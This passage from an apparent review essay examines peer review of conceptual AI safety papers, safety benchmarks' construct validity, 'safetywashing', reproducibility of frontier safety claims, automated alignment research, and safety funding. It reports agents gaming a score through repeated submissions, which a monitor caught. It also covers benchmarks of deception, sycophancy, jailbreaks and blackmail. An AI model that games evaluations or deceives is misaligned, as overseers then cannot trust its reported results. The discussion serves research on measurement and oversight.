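Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about the disagreements and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint submissions was better.

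The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or short highlights and the other recommended 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Organisers also consider broad interest when they choose talks, so these choices may be more subjective than ordinary acceptance decisions. Still, similar disagreement may affect selective tracks such as the 2025 NeurIPS position track.

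Submitting authors may have affected the 2021 results. They knew they had two sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they replied only to the set with the higher average score. Duplicated papers also had a lower acceptance rate than other papers (22.7% compared with 25.8%).

### Random mistakes and shared preferences

To find out why reviewers disagreed in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model that divides each score into three parts:

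score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores that remained after Cortes and Lawrence removed differences in leniency (1.27 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27)). They suspect that some of this difference in opinion arose because reviewers weighted rigour, originality and significance differently, a problem Lee calls commensuration.

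Reviewers also said whether each paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their quality scores. Reviewers could give only two answers to the impact question but ten quality scores, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, reviewers seem to agree less about which unusual papers matter than about which papers are good.

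Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers make mistakes, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because consistent ones could shut out a whole type of paper. Suppose an author submits a paper to three conferences, with an independent 25% chance at each. The chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. If the paper has no experiments, most reviewers everywhere object to that, and the chance at each conference is only 5%, three attempts give 1 − 0.95³ = 14%. Resubmission therefore helps an unlucky author far more than one whose type of work reviewers dislike. Many unlucky authors do eventually succeed. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other publication venues.

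However, the NeurIPS experiments cannot detect an objection that both committees share. If both reject a paper with a sound argument because it has no experiments, their decisions count as agreement. Any such papers in 2021 would be among the 580 that neither committee accepted. Both committees also worked from the same reviewer instructions, which in 2014 included the question of whether a submission was "a complete piece of work, or merely a position paper".

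Later citations partly test whether the committees were right. Among accepted papers from 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between quality scores and citations seven years later (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clear (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation, but Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones.

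In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 published experiments on peer review. He similarly concludes that reviewers are more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good submissions, and that the evidence does not support the common view that peer review is highly ineffective. None of the experiments could compare reviewers' judgements with the true quality of the work. If the pattern holds for conceptual safety papers, reviewers would exclude most confused arguments, but their choices among the competent ones would depend partly on chance.

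### Penalties for novelty and for mixing disciplines

Much of the evidence on how reviewers treat unusual work comes from studies of grant review. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at a US medical school, where researchers submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and rated the likely impact of each from 1 to 10.

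To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers then ranked proposals by the share of their keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science publications. Twelve keywords form 66 pairs, so if 11 of them were new, the share would be 17%.

The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), after adjusting for differences in topic, the author's record and features such as length. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, while among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), found that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's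 expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about 7 places out of 150.

The experiment randomised who judged each proposal but could not randomise the proposal's novelty, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel proposals may have had worse prospects. The novelty estimate also uses only 689 of the scores, because the researchers lacked detailed information on authors from outside the host university.

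Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. This is some evidence against the discounting argument, which implies more disagreement about work that is harder to judge. Low scores with ordinary disagreement suggest either that the novel proposals were worse or that evaluators shared a mistaken view of them. The team favours the second explanation and thinks that experts judge new ideas with mental models that work well only on familiar problems. In that case, adding more reviewers and averaging their scores would not remove the penalty for novelty.

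Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants described their projects with codes for 1,238 research fields and gave each code a percentage. From these, the researchers calculated a score between 0, for a project in a single field, and 1, for an even mix of very distant fields. A project that combines biology and art therefore scores higher than one that combines biochemistry and genetics. Their fitted equation is

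probability of funding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

This gives a single-field project a 20.5% chance of funding, compared with 17.4% for a project with a score of 0.5 and 14.7% for one with the maximum score. The relationship remained after controlling for the applicants' main field, their institution and the number of investigators. It also appeared in nearly all fields, so collaboration between researchers from more and less successful fields does not fully explain it.

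Because the data include unsuccessful proposals, they establish a gap in success rates, but they don't show that the gap is unjustified. Bromham and colleagues note that panels may lack the expertise to assess every part of a mixed project, but also that mixed proposals may differ in average quality.

Novelty can also affect how finished papers fare. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 and measured novelty by looking for new combinations of earlier knowledge. Novel papers typically appeared in journals with a lower-than-expected impact factor, a measure based on how often other work cites a journal's recent articles. They also received fewer citations in the short term, and their citation counts varied more. Papers that cited highly novel work were themselves more likely to be highly cited.

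The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2016) summarised the study as showing that peer evaluators are often overly cautious about unusual work. But citation records contain no reviews, and some authors may have chosen less prominent journals without trying the leading ones. The study gives firmer support to the concern that a hiring committee counting citations two or three years after publication may underrate a novel paper, even if every reviewer treated it fairly.

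### Specialist reviewers

Because the medical school assigned evaluators at random, the researchers could measure the effect of expertise more reliably than that of novelty. Evaluators whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. The choice of evaluators also changed the ranking considerably. When the researchers used only the scores of the closest evaluators, a proposal moved by about 32 places on average.

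This complicates the idea that conceptual safety papers need more suitable reviewers, because specialists might judge these papers more accurately and still give them lower marks. However, the evaluators in the experiment were all accomplished medical researchers, and philosophy and machine-learning engineering are probably much further apart than any two of the evaluators' fields.

Some evidence suggests that closeness to reviewers helps applicants. A study by Li, discussed by Boudreau and colleagues, found that proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to receive grants if they cited members of the review committee. Committee members knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, so personal or professional ties may have played a part.

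Reviewers who each judge a project from their own discipline may also miss the value of the whole. Bammer (2016), in *Is Peer Review an Achilles Heel for Interdisciplinary Work?*, gives an example from her own research on whether doctors could prescribe heroin to dependent users. The project needed demographers to estimate the number of users, philosophers to assess the ethics and economists to predict the effect on the drug market. Only the economists' work was ground-breaking within their own discipline. The project also had to answer police concerns that were on none of these disciplines' agendas.

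A conceptual safety paper may have the same problem if it applies elementary decision theory to the behaviour of AI systems. A decision theorist might find nothing new in the theory, and a machine-learning researcher might see no new method. But Bammer thinks that interdisciplinary proposals may really be weaker, so reviewers may not be at fault. She also thinks that researchers who do such work need to say what makes it outstanding or poor.

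### What machine-learning reviewers ask for

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent decline in the quality of the median review at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences, although authors often complain that machine-learning reviews are getting worse. The study sampled 1,000 reviews from most conference years and measured how much information each review contained, whether authors could act on its comments, and whether the comments referred to specific parts of the paper. The combined measure had correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 with human ratings of 100 reviews.

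The average review contained four or five requests, including both questions and calls for changes. ICLR papers in 2026 had about 3.9 reviews each, so at that rate an author would receive roughly 16 to 19 requests, some of them duplicates. The study does not report how many requests were for experiments. It also doesn't measure whether authors could reasonably fulfil them, which Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest for future research.

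Their measure could even reward the kind of request that conceptual researchers complain about. Suppose a paper argues that a common definition of deception is ambiguous, and a reviewer asks the author to test three more language models. The request would raise the review's score because it is specific and the author can act on it, even though testing more models could not settle the ambiguity. A review that says only that the argument is unconvincing would score lower. The median could therefore stay stable even if many reviewers asked for irrelevant experiments.

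Reviewers' use of AI could make such demands more uniform. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, and these were slightly more alike in wording and content than the others. The researchers also had AI systems review 60 of the papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

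The AI reviewers also reused generic questions. One AI reviewer asked "how does the method handle" something in 21.7% of the papers it reviewed, a question that makes little sense for a paper without a method. By Cortes and Lawrence's reasoning, similar reviewers are a particular risk for unusual papers, because they may misunderstand a second or third submission in the same way as the first. The AI systems gave higher scores than people on average, and Baumann and colleagues did not examine conceptual papers separately, so it is unclear whether AI reviewers would accept fewer of them.

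### Applying these results to conceptual safety work

Conceptual safety papers may not count as novel or interdisciplinary by these studies' measures. A new argument about deceptive AI would score zero on the medical school's measure if it used only familiar keywords, while an experiment that applied a standard benchmark to an unusual subject could score highly. In the Australian data, a purely philosophical project would score zero for interdisciplinarity, and an even mix of philosophy and computer science would score much higher. The novelty penalty therefore applies most directly to conceptual work that makes unfamiliar combinations, and the interdisciplinary penalty to work that spans distant fields.

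If the Australian penalty reduced the odds of acceptance by the same proportion at a conference that accepts 25% of ordinary papers, an extremely interdisciplinary paper would have an 18% chance of acceptance. If such papers made up 4% of submissions, they would make up about 2.9% of accepted papers. A penalty of this size would matter to authors, but a field would nearly disappear from the conference only if the penalty were much larger or very few papers were submitted.

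Gross and Bergstrom's model implies that grant results may also overstate the penalty that novel finished papers face, though perhaps by less for philosophical arguments. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that novel papers still face some disadvantage after completion, but their data cannot show whether it is smaller than the disadvantage that novel proposals face.

None of these studies compares reviews of conceptual safety papers with reviews of similar experimental ones. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment duplicated too few papers to allow that comparison. If 1% of them had been about safety, there would have been only nine safety papers, and perhaps none would have been conceptual.

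A more decisive experiment would change a paper's form while keeping its argument the same. Authors could prepare two versions of a conceptual safety paper, one with a small added experiment that independent experts consider irrelevant to the conclusion. Two committees would each receive one version at random. If reviewers accepted the version with the experiment more often, they would be rewarding something that does not strengthen the argument.

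Such a study would need many papers because committees often disagree about the same paper. If they disagreed on 23% of papers, as in 2021, the study would need about 180 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in acceptance rates. At 40% disagreement, it would need about 310. Given Silva's low count for agent foundations, organisers would probably have to include other kinds of conceptual work or combine several conferences.

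A cheaper study could use ICLR's public reviews. Researchers could find conceptual and experimental safety papers on similar subjects, extract the reviewers' requests for new experiments, and ask specialists which of those experiments could have changed the paper's conclusion. This would test whether reviewers request irrelevant experiments more often for conceptual papers than for experimental ones, though it would not measure the worth of the rejected papers.

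## Tests of whether benchmark scores measure progress in safety

Reviewers who ask for a benchmark score assume that the score reflects the quality being tested. Much of the credit in safety research depends on this assumption, since 93.8% of the accepted safety papers in Silva's sample use automated metrics. The degree to which a test measures what its makers intend is called construct validity. A test of honesty has low construct validity if any well-informed model can pass it, because a model can be well informed and still lie.

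### How a gain in capability can count as safety

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title is their word for presenting capability improvements as progress in safety. The models they tested are long out of date, but the method works for any set of models.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which included school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then gave them the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most:

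capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. With only two benchmarks whose scores rise together, both weights would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. In the real data, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

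Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation compares two such rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here is an invented case with five models, from the least capable (A) to the most capable (E).

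| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Resistance to flattering users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40 | 71 |
| B | −1 | 52 | 74 |
| C | 0 | 48 | 60 |
| D | 1 | 61 | 66 |
| E | 3 | 70 | 55 |

On the truthfulness test, only B and C are out of order, by one place each, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 120 = 0.9. On the flattery test, the squared differences in rank add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 36) ÷ 120 = −0.8. A developer who trains a larger sixth model can therefore expect a record score on the truthfulness test without doing any safety work. They can announce it as a safety advance and leave out the flattery score, which has probably got worse.

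The real benchmarks covered almost this whole range.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
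| Human Jailbreaks | Resists users' tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Since the capability score captured 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark would correlate with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with it almost as strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* introduced ETHICS, and its first author, Hendrycks, also worked on the study that found this weakness in the benchmark.

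Even the choice of metric can decide the result of such a test. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score adds a calibration error to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is better, at 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925. Across real language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores, but only 0.20 when they used the calibration error alone.

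### What the correlations leave open

A strong correlation between a safety property and capability suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so researchers might do more good elsewhere even if the property is important. A weak correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, because a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The correlations also depend on how the models were developed. Developers may give newer models both more capability and more safety training, which would make capability and safety scores rise together even if neither caused the other.

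Many safety papers avoid part of the problem by testing the same model before and after applying a method. The comparison is more informative when the paper also reports the method's effect on general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

Ren and colleagues doubt that such good practice lasts once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with a clear answer for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on these clear questions correlate with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues also say that work from famous safety teams is labeled "safety" by default, and that applicants describe capability work as safety to attract grants. They don't count how often either happens.

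### Newer models, different benchmarks

Later studies have looked for similar problems in newer models, using other benchmarks. They rely on two standard checks, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains with tests of mathematical reasoning. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some degree with each other (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

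Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected 56 benchmarks and analysed 48, excluding those that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer format. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Some pairs meant to measure bias or refusal of harmful requests had correlations near or below zero. The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

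Scores on some safety tests again correlated with capability. Models' rankings on BBQ, a bias test, were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

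Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. A safety paper could therefore report improvement on three benchmarks that all reward the same style of answer. Desai and colleagues warn, however, that low agreement may not mean the benchmarks are flawed, because safety concepts can have several parts. For example, a model that refuses to help with weapons may still give in to a persistent user.

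The study closest to a replication, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with scores on two knowledge tests. They also collected three outside measures. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When the researchers expanded the sample to about 40 models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, although chance could explain both changes.

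These unstable figures are a reason for caution about any correlation from a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*. The correlation between two of the agent benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models, an apparent trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, also suggests that safety is not closely linked to capability. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on a popular public leaderboard. Scores on older tests of moral or factual knowledge seem most likely to reflect capability rather than safety, while tests of behaviour vary a great deal.

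Tests of behaviour have their own defects. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

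This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could partly distinguish safe from unsafe records. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. But AgentHarm also gave the study's best evidence of validity. Safety on AgentHarm should correlate with resistance to jailbreaks, since both measure compliance with harmful requests, and Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge.

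### Weaknesses on both sides

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences for their attention to construct validity. It warns that a weak link between a task and the ability it represents can lead to unsupported claims, misdirected research and poor policy, and it provides a checklist for developing new benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds technical shortcomings as well as problems with how the tests relate to real-world risks. It recommends that researchers map what they cannot measure as well as what they can.

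Capability benchmarks have the same problem. In Desai and colleagues' data, scores on reasoning tests agreed with scores on knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with one another, so the reasoning tests may not measure reasoning separately. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

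Reviewers therefore can't justify preferring capability papers by saying that their benchmarks are sound. But capability researchers can also discover a benchmark's flaws through ordinary use of the model, as when programmers' experience shows a company that its coding benchmark is misleading. A company with a misleading test of deception may not find out until a model has deceived someone, and it may never find out if the deception goes unnoticed.

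### Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

Experiments are valued partly because other groups can repeat them, but for some of the most consequential safety results, nobody outside the company has the materials to do so. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, calls this an "evidential inversion". Anyone can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test, even though little depends on the result. Yet a company may state that outside testers found no dangerous increase in a model's ability to help with weapons without publishing the test procedure or the reason for the danger threshold.

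The proposal covers published claims that a highly capable model is safe enough for a purpose such as release. Authors would list each claim, its scope and the materials needed to check it, and choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who can check the materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
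| Restricted | Nobody outside | Context only, and no claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

The restricted level would change how much credit a paper could earn. A company could still mention a secret test of weapons knowledge, but reviewers could not accept a paper whose main result depended on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues ranked claims by reproducibility using their own assessment and earlier transparency reports, rather than by counting how many published papers fail. They also focus on claims about the most advanced models, whereas much academic safety research uses open models that anyone can download.

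Readers can inspect every step of a published argument, but when an experiment is withheld, they have to trust whoever produced the score. Publishing the materials would not make a test valid, however, because several laboratories could rerun BBQ, get the same accuracy, and still confuse bias with poor reasoning.

### What a measurable target makes possible

Reasonable benchmarks let researchers test many ideas quickly and discard the bad ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used this approach to automate part of safety research at Anthropic. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery, harmful compliance after a jailbreak, and invented facts. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt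 had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents saw their scores, shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

The design dealt with several of the weaknesses found in benchmarks. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score depended on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

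A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0, rather than the 33% an ordinary average would have given it. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

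On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and improved behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke failures. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the criticism of single scores, but also shows that researchers can reduce the problem by using several different tests. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated submissions of the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

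The researchers also asked 28 people for ideas on seven of the failures. All 28 had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so, but the conditions were very unequal.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours per failure | Up to 8 hours |
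| Chance to see a score and improve | After every attempt | None |
| Ideas tested | About 150 per failure | 30 in total, for seven failures |

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In a fairer test, the researchers gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 new runs. These runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

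The experiment is strong evidence that a good score makes some safety research faster and cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The experiment is weaker evidence about alignment as a whole, because it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training or prevent harm in real use. Studying failures that appear only after days of work would require much longer experiments. Agents would have no score to improve for failures that nobody has yet noticed or learned to measure.

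Somebody also had to decide what each score should represent. The study defines deception, for instance, as a model stating under pressure something it knows to be false. Misleading someone with true statements would fall outside this definition, so agents optimising for the score would have no reason to avoid it. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks while AI agents search for methods. People would then do more of the conceptual work, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests that they may neglect it if funders reward only rising scores.

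The agents did not attempt problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Wentworth's imagined researcher Alice gave up on this problem for lack of progress, and the experiment gives no evidence that an agent without a benchmark would have done better than she did.

### What flawed benchmarks imply for conceptual work

In the earlier invented example, a favourable review meant a 69% chance that a checkable paper was valuable, compared with 27% for a hard-to-check one. Suppose that misleading benchmarks reduce the reviewers' accuracy on checkable papers from 90% to 75%. The 69% chance then falls to

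0.2 × 0.75 ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 43%

Benchmark papers now have a much smaller advantage, so the organisers have less reason to prefer them. But the figure for conceptual papers is still 27%, because reviewers are no better at judging arguments than before. The two figures would be equal only if benchmarks were so misleading that reviewers judged both kinds of paper equally badly.

Ren and colleagues reject replacing bad benchmarks with conceptual work. They call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning. In a forum post about the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they add that abstract arguments, even from very intelligent people, generally fail to match how deep learning behaves. For most of the research areas they studied, they list plausible arguments for and against working on each one, then show that only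 measurement reveals which benchmarks correlate with capability.

Their data support the narrower conclusion that people should measure whether a benchmark's scores correlate with capability, when they can, rather than guess. The study did not count how often theorists' predictions were wrong, and many conceptual papers make no predictions about benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues accept that speculation can help to identify possible failures, and give corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) as an example.

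One advantage of measurement is that researchers can find mistakes by reanalysing scores. Ren and colleagues could discover that ETHICS scores largely follow capability because many models had been tested on the benchmark, and they published that criticism in the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. If a conceptual paper had confused moral knowledge with moral behaviour, there would have been no scores to reanalyse, and a reader would have had to notice the mistake in the argument.

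## Grant and spending records

Spending records show roughly how much money goes to safety and capability research. Funders also explain in their calls for proposals, more openly than most reviewers do, which kinds of safety work they want and why they hesitate over others.

### How much money there is

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what the main private funders of AI safety give. Many of its figures are best guesses based on public announcements. The averages below were calculated by simple division.

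| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1.8M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not given | | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $390,000 | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not given | | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $26,000 | $6M |
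| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | | $4M |

These rows add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice, because one funder may give through another. The 2026 total is especially uncertain. For example, the bulletin doubles the growth of the first half of the year for Longview.

Published figures differ even for the largest entry. The bulletin counts $400 million in public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds in 2025 alone, but Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported a little over $205 million since January 2024. The bulletin may cover more programmes, or include grants that Coefficient Giving published later.

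The totals include policy work, training programmes and other activities besides research, but leave out government grants and spending on safety teams inside AI companies. They could therefore be higher or lower than the amount actually spent on safety research.

On the capability side, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives unusually detailed figures. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts the cost of serving customers ($2.38 billion) and the most that free access could have cost ($640 million), leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. That figure includes computing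 for Anthropic's safety research but excludes salaries.

Someone who wants a dramatic ratio of capability to safety spending has several figures to choose from.

| Capability figure | Safety figure | Ratio | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contracts for future computing capacity, about $800 billion | Gifts in 2025, $540 million | 1,500 to 1 | Covers several years, and much of the capacity may serve customers |
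| OpenAI's total costs in 2025, $34 billion | Gifts in 2025, $540 million | 63 to 1 | Includes the cost of running a business |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, doubled to a full year, $11.9 billion | Gifts expected in 2026, $1.8 billion | 7 to 1 | Covers one company and includes its safety research |

The first two ratios are worthless as comparisons of research. Data centres and chips are also used to answer customers' questions, so capital spending on them is not a measure of research spending. The OpenAI figure comes from press reports of its audited accounts, which Cape Fear Advisors summarise in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that amount went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The third ratio is less misleading but still mixes different things. The figures support the more modest claim that a single developer spends several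 times as much on computing for training, research and internal use as private donors give to safety work of every kind.

The spending gap is between two research aims, safety and capability, and it has an obvious commercial cause. Investors pay for capability research because they expect customers to buy the results. They would pay for it even if every reviewer admired safety papers, so the gap cannot show that anyone undervalues conceptual methods.

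Donors' money may also come to depend on the same companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. This projection covers all causes, and only part of the money would reach AI safety.

Funding could grow without a matching increase in the number of people who judge proposals. The bulletin lists 70 staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. That works out to $5.7 million per person at $400 million, and would be $14 million at $1 billion. If hiring does not keep pace, staff will have good reason to prefer a few large grants to organisations they know over many small ones to individuals with unfamiliar ideas.

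### Coefficient Giving's call for technical research

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million.

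The funder described 21 research areas. It marked its favourites with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger. The next table sorts the areas by the main kind of work each description invites, which involves judgement. The list shows what the funder asked for, which may differ from what it paid for.

| Main kind of work | Starred | Unmarked | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments or engineering | 7 | 9 | 1 |
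| Mathematical theory, at least in large part | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arguments and definitions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any new technical agenda | 0 | 0 | 1 |

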